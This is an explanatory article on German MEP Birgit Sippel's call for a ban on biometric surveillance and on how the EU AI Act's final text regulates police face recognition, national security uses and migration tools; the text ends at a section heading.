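# Birgit Sippel's judgment of the EU AI Act deal on police and biometric use

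## What Sippel asked for before the deal

Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, called for a ban on biometric surveillance while the European Union's AI Act was still being negotiated. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of uses, allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses under conditions such as risk management and human oversight, and leaves most other software largely alone. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the text in December 2023, after a long dispute over how far police and other authorities may use AI to recognise people by their faces. The deal gave police, security services and migration authorities wide exceptions, and Parliament adopted it in March 2024.

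Sippel has been a member of the Parliament since 2009. Her party, the SPD, belongs to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and in 2014 she became the group's coordinator in the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), according to the OECD's *Birgit Sippel*. The group re-elected her in 2022 for the third time in a row, according to *Birgit Sippel*, a profile by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). From 2020 she was also a vice-chair of Parliament's temporary special committee on AI, which studied the subject before the legislation arrived. She has been rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position on a law and negotiates it, on three files: e-Privacy, which concerns the confidentiality of electronic communications; e-Evidence, which lets investigators demand data from service providers in other member states; and the screening of third-country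 nationals at the EU's external borders. Two of those files directly concern what investigators and border authorities may do, so she was already familiar with the subject of the AI Act's exceptions.

A coordinator runs a political group's business in one committee. She assigns files to her colleagues, works with them towards a common position and organises their votes, but she does not negotiate every law herself. The S&D's lead negotiator on the AI Act was Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the internal market committee, which handled the law jointly with LIBE. He was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, alongside Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. What Benifei won or conceded in the negotiations is therefore not direct evidence of what Sippel thought.

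### Live cameras, recorded footage and the trilogue

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count because the owner takes part.

The Commission's draft of the law distinguished between real-time and post-remote biometric identification. A real-time system captures a face, compares it and produces a name without significant delay, as when a camera at a railway station checks every passing traveller against a list of wanted people. Post-remote identification uses existing footage, as when police investigating a burglary take last week's recording from a shop's security camera and run the burglar's face through a database. The Commission considered live use more dangerous because its effects are immediate and leave little chance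 to check or correct a match. It proposed to prohibit live use by police in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions, and to treat identification from recordings as high-risk but lawful.

After the Commission drafts a law, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in talks called a trilogue, until they agree on one text. Parliament's negotiators expect to give up some of its position in these talks. A demand like Sippel's could therefore be rejected by her colleagues in Parliament or dropped later in the bargaining with governments.

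### The amendments of June 2022

Sippel first set out her demands in detail on 13 June 2022, when committee members tabled their amendments to the draft. Parltrack, a database that republishes Parliament's documents, lists those under her name in *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The list does not show co-signatories and in several places contains competing wordings for the same paragraph, so it is better evidence of what she was willing to sign than of what she drafted.

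The amendments to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, all point towards a full ban on police use of face recognition. Recital 19 of the draft set out three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, including missing children; averting a threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects of listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Two amendments under Sippel's name delete the whole paragraph. Others delete the accompanying safeguards, including limits in time and place and the requirement that a judge or an independent authority approve each use. Deleting these safeguards is consistent with Sippel's civil-liberties politics, because a full ban would make them unnecessary.

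The amendments also reach further than the Commission's prohibition. Amendment 447 covers privately accessible and online spaces as well as public ones. It also drops the premise that police use of a system on recordings is milder than live use, stating that there is "little difference on the impact" for the people concerned. It concludes that nobody should sell such systems or put them into use.

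Sippel also put her name to proposals to ban predictive policing, meaning software that estimates who will offend or where, on the ground that it violates the presumption of innocence, and to proposals against AI polygraphs and emotion recognition. Another proposal would have exempted purely military AI from the law but covered military systems that also have civilian uses. The proposed bans applied to particular practices rather than to all police AI. Under Amendment 577, police and judicial applications that could significantly affect people's lives would count as high-risk, which means they would be lawful under conditions.

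### The speech of 8 November 2022

Five months later, on Tuesday 8 November 2022, she made the case in public at a European Parliament meeting between MEPs and campaigners against biometric mass surveillance. The published account is a press release, *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States for a strong ban*, by the moderator, Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who sat with the Greens. The invitation, Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), gives the date and names Sippel among the ten MEPs hosting the meeting, with Benifei and their S&D colleague Petar Vitanov. Silicon Republic's *EU lawmakers are calling for a full ban on biometric surveillance* (2022), published two days after the meeting, gives the same date.

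Sippel spoke for just under five minutes, going by the timings of the audio recording, and Breyer printed extracts with one cut marked. In them she calls for a ban on the use of biometric surveillance systems. She then names three of the EU's own central databases: SIS, the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on people and objects sought by police and border guards; VIS, which holds visa applications; and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. Article 83 of the draft initially exempted these and similar systems from the law. Sippel called the exemption a loophole and wanted it deleted. It matters most for foreigners, whose data fill much of these databases, and the final deal addressed it separately from police cameras.

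Many in the room had described biometric mass surveillance as a future they did not want, and Sippel responded that it was already happening. She said further AI systems must not "automate and normalise a culture of suspicion against persons". She promised that they would all fight for a strong position in Parliament. The published passage ends with her saying that "even if we could have systems without any error rates, we cannot accept them."

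That last sentence is the most important thing she is on record as saying about the subject, because it objects to checking people's faces at all. Another common and serious objection to face recognition is that it makes mistakes, and makes more of them with some groups of people than with others, but a manufacturer can answer that by building a better product. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand. Police get 100 false alarms. Perfect software would give them none, but it would still check all 100,000 people against a list, though nearly all of them had given no cause for it. On Sippel's view, better accuracy doesn't address her objection, and a flawless system is arguably worse because it makes surveillance more effective.

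Her June amendments were less clear-cut. Amendment 456 lists the technical weaknesses of face recognition, including its poorer performance on children, and concludes "in light of this" that remote identification should be prohibited. That reasoning alone would not justify keeping the prohibition once the technology improved. Amendment 447 contains the stronger argument that such systems may create a feeling of constant surveillance and deter people from exercising their freedom of assembly. The Commission had written that sentence about live identification but still allowed the exceptions.

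Others took the same position as Sippel. After Parliament's vote the following June, Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International UK said that no fix, "technical or otherwise", could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. One reply remains open, which the centre-right made in 2023: the surveillance is harmful, but finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent attack outweighs that harm.

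Breyer wrote that the meeting ended with several commitments to refuse any trilogue agreement without a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but he did not say who made them. Silicon Republic attributed the promise to the MEPs collectively. In the published extracts, Sippel promised only to fight for a strong position in Parliament and did not say how she would vote if the governments refused it. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said she doubted that a ban would survive, because the member states wanted these surveillance tools. She said that only Germany had opposed them in the Council so far, because of its coalition agreement.

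### Parliament's position of June 2023

The two committees voted on their joint text on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists Sippel among the 83 members in favour, with 7 against and 12 abstaining. All 23 S&D members listed voted in favour.

Sippel voted for a compromise that banned live identification in publicly accessible spaces without exceptions, which was a large part of what she had asked for. It also banned identification from recordings of such spaces, but it let police run a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that had already taken place, if a judge authorised it first. Benifei defended this arrangement to the full chamber in June as the right balance. In November he had called for a complete ban that would also cover recorded footage, and the amendments under Sippel's name had treated live and later use as almost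 equally harmful. Both had accepted less than a complete ban by May 2023, before negotiations with governments began.

The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and Parliament's largest, wanted to reopen the ban on live biometric identification. Its members argued for exceptions in the plenary debate of 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, said that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. He argued that lawmakers should protect citizens from AI but also let the authorities use it to protect citizens. Andreas Schwab of Germany asked for respect for countries that had suffered from terrorism, and insisted that his group wanted total surveillance to stay illegal. Javier Zarzalejos of Spain complained that opponents brought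 up China whenever anyone raised a legitimate security concern, even though the proposal concerned states under the rule of law. Krzysztof Hetman and Henna Virkkunen both said that a court would have to authorise each use.

This position was more careful than its opponents sometimes admitted, but members of the group disagreed about how wide the exceptions should be. Schwab spoke of two, for missing children and terrorism. Lenaers added serious criminals, and Geoffroy Didier of France put the threshold at offences punishable by at least three years in prison. The third exception would matter a great deal in practice. Breyer pointed out in the same debate that courts always have thousands of people on wanted lists, so such a rule might let cameras run all the time. His objection is much weaker against a search for one child that lasts a few hours and covers one town. Sippel's principle rules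 out that search too, and the amendments under her name had deleted the exception for missing children along with the rest.

She did not defend the principle in the chamber. The full record of the debate contains neither a speech nor a written statement by her, and none of the entries in Parltrack's *62 Plenary speeches of Birgit SIPPEL*, which run from 2019 to 2024, concerns the AI Act. Her silence may not mean much, since groups tend to give their speaking time to the members who worked on a file. Vitanov spoke for the S&D and argued largely that the technology makes mistakes. He recalled that soldiers had fooled a Pentagon detection system by somersaulting past it, and said that criminals would also find ways to hide while innocent people suffered from biased results. He added that a flawed technology is flawed no matter who uses it. His argument differed from Sippel's, and better software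 could weaken it. The group was not unanimous. Mihai Tudose, a Romanian S&D member, complained in writing that the text did not always strike the best balance between human rights and the use of AI against crime and terrorism.

Parliament adopted its position the next day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its file on the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EPP's exceptions failed, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the plenary left the committees' version unchanged. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported that, besides its rules on remote identification, the position banned predictive policing, the use of biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or religion, and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build databases. Campaigners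 wrote on EUbusiness that it also banned emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, by police and at borders. The minutes of the vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), give no names, so Sippel's roll-call vote in committee is firmer evidence that she supported this text.

Negotiators opened the trilogue that same evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric*. Parliament now had to negotiate its ban on live identification with the governments that Hahn had warned about.

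## What the deal allowed the police to do

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act on Friday 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks. Parliament gave up its complete ban on live face recognition by police and accepted a prohibition with three exceptions. No statement by Sippel on these police rules has come to light. Her newsletter *Themen der Plenarwoche* (2026) concerns a later revision of the Act, but she may have commented on the deal in an earlier issue. Within days of the deal, two members of the German Bundestag from her party, Marvi and Zorn (2023), wrote in *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* that the EU was the first in the world to regulate AI comprehensively, though they were not speaking for her.

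The European Parliament announced "narrow exceptions" for the police. These would require a judge's prior approval and apply only to a strict list of crimes. Nobody could check this against the legal text yet because it wasn't finished. Officials wrote it over the following weeks, and in several places it was less strict than the announcement.

### Three exceptions for live cameras

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act (Council of the EU, 2024) prohibits real-time identification by police in publicly accessible spaces unless it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes. The European Commission later explained how it interprets these purposes in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited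 artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons. Parliament's announcement had mentioned only the victims, as had the governments' list of demands for the talks, which Maximilian Henning published in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Not every disappearance justifies a search, since adults have a right to disappear. The Commission suggests looking for signs such as a suicide note or a mental illness.

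The police may also use live identification to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The standard for terrorism is lower, because the attack need only be "genuine and foreseeable". The Commission takes this phrase from the Court of Justice's rulings on data retention. Under those rulings, concrete circumstances must point to a threat, so a general fear of terrorism isn't enough. The police don't have to know whom they are looking for. If they have information that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, the Commission would let them compare the faces of passers-by with a database of the group's members.

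The remaining exception is for finding suspects and convicted fugitives. The offence must be one of 16 kinds listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list includes terrorism, murder and rape, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. Parliament's side gained a higher threshold than the three years in the Commission's draft, and a shorter list than the governments wanted, which also included computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Burglary is not on the final list, so police may not run a live search for a burglar, even in one neighbourhood over one weekend.

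The exceptions for wanted suspects could also be broad enough to defeat the rule. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Breyer supported his warning from the June 2023 debate with a figure: more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, enough in his view to justify permanent surveillance of any public space.

The Commission reads the law differently from Breyer. Under its guidelines, for example, police may not set up cameras at the entrances to a city festival and compare every visitor with a watchlist merely in the hope that a wanted person turns up. They may look for a particular man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reasons to believe he will be there. Article 5(2) of the Act supports this reading, since it permits live use only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted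 individual". The permanent surveillance Breyer describes is therefore hard to reconcile with the text. But he is right that much depends on how good a tip has to be before a judge accepts it, and the Act doesn't settle that.

### From national law to annual report

The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law permitting live identification. Each state may allow all three purposes, some of them or none. Where no such law exists, any live use by police has been illegal since 2 February 2025. For anyone who wants a full ban, this is the most valuable safeguard in the Act, because a country can keep the ban by not passing a law. It also allows each national parliament to debate the question again.

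Before using a system, the police must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They must describe the technology, the database and the people affected, including passers-by, and explain what they will do about mistakes. The governments had wanted to let police postpone this assessment in an emergency, but the final text does not allow it. Police must also register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they may use it first and register it later. The entry goes into a non-public section, so citizens cannot look up which systems their police have.

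Each search then needs its own authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. Allowing an administrative authority to give this authorisation was another late loosening of the rules. Parliament's announcement and the governments' own list of demands had both referred to judicial authorisation. The European Commission tries to limit the effect of this change by citing a Court of Justice ruling that a prosecutor involved in an investigation is not independent. The court or authority must find, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that it goes no further than necessary in time, place and the people it covers.

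In an urgent case, police may start a search without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The governments had asked for 48. Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision, so national law has to set one. If approval is refused, police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They may keep footage lawfully acquired under another law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, so they could still have a station's ordinary security recordings. Even an approved search cannot by itself justify an arrest, because the Act forbids any decision with adverse legal effects that is based solely on the system's output.

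Police must report each use to the national market surveillance and data protection authorities. These authorities report to the Commission once a year, and the Commission publishes aggregate figures without sensitive operational details. The governments' list would have gone further by requiring information on the purpose and scope of each use and letting the Commission open its own inquiries. Article 5 requires only the number of decisions on requests and their results, although the Commission may request more in its template.

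### The looser rule for recorded footage

Parliament's main limits on searches of recordings were that they had to involve a serious crime and that a judge had to approve them. The governments wanted neither limit. In the list that Henning published, they proposed only to treat these searches as high-risk and to have police notify the supervisors.

The compromise announced in December looked close to Parliament's version. Police could use post-remote identification only to search for a person convicted or suspected of "a serious crime". The next day, EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) noted that nobody had yet said what counted as serious. EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network of organisations that campaign on privacy and civil liberties online.

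This limit was later removed. The fullest account is in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a statement by Reclaim Your Face, a coalition campaigning against the technology. According to the statement, the December deal had confined searches of recordings to serious cross-border crimes. In the "technical" discussions that followed, the governments pressed Parliament to delete this limit and weaken the other safeguards, although the Spanish officials leading the talks for the Council had promised that nothing of substance would change. France reportedly pushed hardest, with the Paris Olympics a few months away.

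The coalition is a party to the dispute, but members of Parliament from two other political camps confirm the main point. Svenja Hahn, the German liberal, said the original agreement had not included searches of recordings without court approval, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. Breyer complained that the new text fell short of Parliament's press release and covered petty offences. He expected cities to use it against homeless people for trespassing and graffiti sprayers for damaging property.

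The published rule, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full, supports these claims. Article 26(10) applies when police search for a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence". It no longer includes the word "serious", and it sets no list of offences or minimum sentence. Police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and they can use the extra time without showing that the case was urgent. The deciding authority may be administrative and need not be independent, but a court must be able to review its decision.

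The police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption is large, because identifying an unknown face is the most obvious reason to run a recording through a database.

Each search must still be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and police must record it in the case file and report annually on their use of such systems. If the authority refuses to authorise a search, police must stop it and delete the personal data linked to it. They may never use the technology in an untargeted way, "without any link" to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a missing person. *Recital 95*, a part of the Act's preamble reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that police should work from a closed set of legally acquired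 footage. These limits are stricter than the governments had offered, but the ban on untargeted use is weak because any link to a foreseeable threat of any offence satisfies it.

The distinction between the two regimes is also thin. According to the European Commission, identification stops being real-time, at the latest, when the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. If police screen visitors as they enter a concert, the strict rule applies. If they film everyone and run the footage through the system after the concert because something happened there, the loose rule applies, even though the system may process the same faces.

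### An abducted child and a stolen phone

Suppose a man abducts a child, and a witness hears him say that he is taking her to the central station. The police want to use the station's cameras to compare every passing face with her photograph. They may do this only if the country has a law permitting it. If they have already completed the impact assessment and there is no time to get approval first, they can start immediately, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. They must limit the search to places and hours that fit the evidence, and officers must check any match before they act on it.

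Suppose someone steals a phone from a shop and the security camera records his face. The police may not use live cameras to look for him, because theft is not one of the listed offences. They may run a still from the recording through a database of known offenders, probably without anyone's approval, since the footage of the theft is an objective fact linked to the offence. If they then want to search a week of recordings from the station to find out where he went, they must request authorisation within 48 hours.

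| | Live search for the child | Search of recordings for the phone thief |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Illegal | Illegal |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Illegal | Illegal unless the theft counts as a serious crime |
| Announcement, December 2023 | Legal with a judge's approval | Illegal unless the theft counts as a serious crime |
| Published law | Legal if national law permits it and an authority approves | Legal, probably without approval for the first identification |

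A full ban is hardest to defend in the case of the live search, because few voters would want the police to leave those cameras off. It is much easier to defend in the case of the phone theft, because a small theft is a weak reason to run face recognition. Yet cases like this are where the final law departs furthest from the compromise announced in December.

The full ban that Sippel had supported would also have applied beyond the police. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits only the use of live systems for law enforcement, so companies may still sell them. The prohibition doesn't cover a shopping mall that looks for shoplifters for its own purposes, or any search of an online space, though data protection law may still prevent these uses. The Commission writes that police may even install cameras capable of face recognition outside places of worship and doctors' offices, provided they don't use them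 to identify people indiscriminately.

### Did the deal prevent mass surveillance?

Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, promised "strong safeguards for our citizens and our democracies" against abuses of technology by public authorities. Two months later the European Parliament (2024) described police use as "prohibited in principle", with exceptions in exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations. The Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, justifies the exceptions on the grounds that in a few situations the public interest outweighs the risks.

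This defence has considerable merit. The law does forbid police to scan a crowd just in case they find something. It also replaced few existing limits, since by Reclaim Your Face's own account member states were already using face recognition on recordings "with abandon". They could have continued if the talks had collapsed. EDRi conceded that the conditions for live use were narrower than the governments had wanted.

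EDRi nevertheless called the overall package on biometric surveillance "at best lukewarm". Its adviser Ella Jakubowska said the EU had for the first time taken steps to legalise live face recognition in public. Reclaim Your Face argued that by setting conditions for practices that have no place in a democracy, the Act makes them respectable. Breyer accused Parliament of "ending up legitimising" biometric mass surveillance after setting out to ban it.

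"Legalise" overstates the Act's legal effect, because live identification remains illegal until a national parliament permits it. But the critics have a point about its political effect, since a government that wants the technology now has a model for its law and can say that the EU has approved it.

Their case is even stronger when police use recorded footage. The European Commission gives the example of a man who organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence that carries at most six months in prison. Police compare street-camera footage with photographs from social media to identify him. The AI Act treats this search as high-risk but does not prohibit it. Other law may still protect him. In a footnote, the Commission doubts that the search would be strictly necessary, as data protection law requires, and cites *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 judgment in which the European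 Court of Human Rights found the use of face recognition against a protester disproportionate.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "targeted". The negotiators meant that police look for one particular person, but a live system still examines every passer-by to find that person. The safeguards limit how often and for how long this happens, but Sippel objects to the checking itself. By her standard, the three exceptions are unacceptable even when the police obey every condition.

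### What governments have done with it

In the summer of 2025, Hesse became the first German state to use live face recognition, in the area around Frankfurt's railway station. In a 2026 Bundestag paper, opponents called this a *Dammbruch* (the breaking of a dam) and argued that allowing such identification in public would end the right to anonymity there. The Bundestag's research service has examined a package of new digital powers for police investigations, including whether they would conflict with Article 26(10) or with the Act's separate ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

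Fines for breaking the prohibitions have been possible since August 2025, but about a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines said the rule on searching recordings, Article 26(10), would apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and Article 26(10) may be among them. If so, only national law and the EU's data protection rules currently bind police who search recordings.

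## National security, borders and migration authorities in the deal

The governments kept their armed forces and intelligence services outside the AI Act, so its limits on police cameras and recordings do not apply to them. The Act covers border and asylum authorities, but its ban on live face recognition does not apply to border checks. No comment by Sippel on either part of the deal has been found.

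### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Under Article 2(3), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it also covers a private contractor that runs software for an intelligence service.

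The governments' main argument for the exemption is legal. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which the Act's preamble refers to, leaves national security to the member states. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service, adds practical reasons. Armies and intelligence services often cannot follow the Act's procedures during a war or while gathering intelligence, and its transparency duties could conflict with a country's defence interests. But the Act already lets police register their systems in a non-public database, which weakens the argument from secrecy. The governments could have asked for the same treatment for their intelligence services instead of a complete exemption.

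Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, traces this wording to 2021, when the governments sought almost the same exemption in the e-Privacy Regulation, one of Sippel's own files. They were responding to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *La Quadrature du Net*, that the national-security exemption covers only what the state does by itself, so EU law applies when a government makes a telephone company store its customers' data. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, and Vogiatzoglou argues that it may therefore conflict with the EU treaties, which rank above the Act.

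In 2022 Sippel signed a proposal to exempt purely military AI. The final exemption also covers national security, a much vaguer term.

### Could a government relabel police work?

Civil-liberties groups fear that governments will call ordinary policing or border control "national security" to escape the Act. The member states have no common definition of the term. Vogiatzoglou also cites the scandal over Pegasus, a phone spyware program, as a case where governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

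The word "exclusively" offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a city's police buy face recognition to look for murder suspects, and the domestic intelligence service borrows it for a week to look for foreign spies. The software now has more than one use, but under recital 24 of the Act, which the data protection firm DATUREX reprints, a system sold for police work "should not fall within the scope" of the Act when someone uses it for national security. The Act therefore covers only the murder investigation. An intelligence service's tool likewise comes under the Act as soon as police use it to investigate crime, even temporarily. Because the exemption depends on the purpose of each use, a false national security label could work even for software that the police use every day.

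A stronger safeguard is the Court of Justice's narrow definition of national security. It covers threats that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Serious crime alone isn't enough. The German research service applied this test to the interior ministry's draft laws on comparing photographs with pictures from the internet. The drafts mention terrorism, but they also let the authorities look for witnesses and victims, and check the identity of asylum seekers who have no link to any crime. The Deutscher Bundestag's researchers concluded that the exemption does not cover such broad powers, so the AI Act applies. (The SPD had agreed to this kind of photo matching in its 2025 coalition agreement, but that is the party's position and not evidence of Sippel's.)

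The fear is therefore exaggerated for ordinary policing, at least where a court examines the case, but much more realistic for terrorism. According to the same researchers, a technology that the authorities use exclusively against terrorism falls outside the Act. Yet police who use live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack must meet all the conditions of Article 5. A government could avoid those conditions by giving the search to its intelligence service, without having to mislabel anything.

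Other law would still apply. Every member state is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security, and EU data protection law applies if the data came from a company or from the police. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that the exemption will be very useful in practice, and thinks it may turn out to be mostly a "power play". Intelligence services often depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier that sells the same product to them and to the police has to make it comply with the Act. This is more reassuring about the quality of the software than about its use, since outsiders can hardly challenge a search they never hear of.

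### Lie detectors, risk scores and live cameras

Migration authorities have no comparable exemption. The Act classifies four groups of their tools as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples:

- lie detectors, such as software that rates a traveller's credibility from speech and behaviour during an interview with a border guard;
- risk assessments of individuals, such as a score for how likely a visa applicant is to overstay;
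- tools that help officials decide on asylum, visa or residence applications, such as software that infers an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, including surveillance towers that alert a patrol when someone approaches the border. Checks of whether a travel document is genuine are not in this group.

The AI Act does not ban the tools it classes as high-risk, but that status does not make them legal. The Act's third annex, as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, covers these tools only in so far as other EU or national law permits them. In *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Evelien Brouwer regrets the lack of a ban, particularly on lie detectors, which the EU's data protection authorities had wanted to prohibit. The EU had funded a pilot called iBorderCtrl, in which an animated border guard questioned travellers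 and software checked their tiny facial movements for signs of lying. Experts told the EU that such methods are pseudo-science. Amendments under Sippel's name had also opposed AI polygraphs, so on this point the law went against her position.

The ban on emotion recognition could have solved much of this problem. Parliament's position of June 2023 had extended it to borders, but the deal limited it to workplaces and education. The European Civic Forum's *After the trilogues, the EU AI Act falls short of needed guarantees* (2023), a statement by a network of civic associations, criticised the deal for leaving out policing, border control and migration, where it said such systems do the most harm. The Act therefore allows a border guard to use software to read a refugee's mood, although a refugee has far more to lose from a mistake than an employee does.

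The AI Act also treats live face recognition differently at the border, because the ban in Article 5 concerns law enforcement. Police need one of the three exceptions to scan a town square for suspects. The European Commission classifies the use of live camera images to identify travellers for border control, by comparing them with stored faces, as high-risk. Border guards therefore do not need a court's approval for each search under Article 5, and no list of serious crimes limits whom they may look for. By the standard of Sippel's 2022 speech, this is an important gap, since the cameras check everyone who passes.

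Some duties for high-risk systems are also weaker for migration authorities and police. Normally, two trained people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Article 14(5) lets these authorities drop the second check if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Brouwer objects that the Act does not explain when that is the case.

The second check can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly identified. Suppose a system wrongly matches 100 of 100,000 travellers and an officer overlooks one false match in ten. Ten travellers would be wrongly identified after one officer's check, and a second officer who is equally careful and checks independently would reduce that to one.

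Article 49(4) keeps the register entries for these systems out of public view, so an asylum seeker's lawyer cannot look up which software an authority has registered. The lawyer can still ask how a system affected the client's case, because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of important decisions based on a high-risk system. Parliament also secured a duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

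Software that forecasts migration in general, without assessing individuals, does not count as high-risk. Brouwer considers this a mistake, partly because such forecasts can involve monitoring what people write on social media. She also worried that the high-risk list omits software that recognises dialects or extracts data from phones. The Commission's examples partly address this concern, since they treat both as high-risk if officials rely on the results to judge an asylum claim. But a tool that only lists all the locations stored on someone's phone may be exempt from the high-risk duties as a "preparatory task", even though those locations could decide whether officials believe the person's story.

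### From Article 83 to Article 111

Sippel had wanted to delete Article 83 of the draft, which exempted large EU databases. The final law replaces that exemption with a deadline. Under Article 111(1), reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of these databases that are in service before 2 August 2027 must comply with the Act by 31 December 2030. The rule covers the three databases Sippel had named, SIS, VIS and Eurodac. It also covers newer ones, including the Entry/Exit System, which records when non-EU travellers cross the external border, and ETIAS, which will screen travellers who do not need a visa.

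The AI Act's prohibitions have covered these databases since 2 February 2025, because the delay granted to the databases applies "without prejudice" to Article 5, which contains the prohibitions. The delay concerns the Act's other duties, such as risk management and human oversight. Brouwer writes that the ban on live face recognition will not apply to police use of the databases until 2031, but the published text contradicts her.

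The 2026 amendment did not move the date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the second paragraph of Article 111 and added a fourth, but left the first unchanged. It did postpone the duties for newly introduced high-risk border and asylum tools until 2 December 2027. The deadlines are now as follows:

| High-risk system | Must meet the high-risk duties |
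|---|---|
| Border or asylum tool introduced from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Border or asylum tool that authorities already used before then | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

Sippel's demand was partly met. The exemption is gone and the bans apply now, but the databases do not have to meet the remaining duties until seven years after the deal. There is no evidence that her speech caused the change.

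The delay matters more if the authorities add more AI to the databases in the meantime. When Brouwer wrote in late 2024, neither the planned checks in ETIAS nor the automatic gates at airports used AI, although EU agencies were considering it. A component that goes into service in July 2027 gets almost three and a half years to comply, while one introduced in January 2028 gets no grace period. This encourages the authorities to introduce AI quickly, when a safety law should discourage them from rushing.

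### The case for and against the border rules

Erik Marquardt, a German Green member of the European Parliament, criticised the deal on behalf of migrants and refugees in *The world's first AI law*. He wrote that Parliament had not managed to regulate live surveillance at the borders. He feared that profiling and automated risk assessments would violate the rights of asylum seekers, and that errors could lead authorities to send people back to places where they are in danger. He thought the Act would do little to prevent this. He also complained that there was no reliable data on how often such systems, particularly face recognition, make mistakes.

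Marquardt nevertheless said his group was satisfied with the outcome overall. He listed the ban on live identification in public places as one of its successes and the lack of a ban on biometric surveillance as one of its concessions. He speaks for the Greens, not for Sippel, whose objection did not depend on errors.

The governments' case for the looser border rules is easiest to understand at a busy crossing, where guards have to identify people quickly and some travellers have no papers or use false ones. Having a second officer check every match takes time and staff, and a public list of systems could help smugglers avoid them. Under Recital 60 of the Act, authorities must still never use AI to circumvent the Refugee Convention or to return people to persecution.

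These arguments justify only some of the flexibility. Smugglers might benefit from knowing where a camera stands or how it works, but it is much less clear how they would benefit from knowing that an asylum office uses software to analyse accents. A recital guides the interpretation of a law without creating an enforceable right of its own, so it is no substitute for having a second officer check for false matches.

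### The question of March 2026

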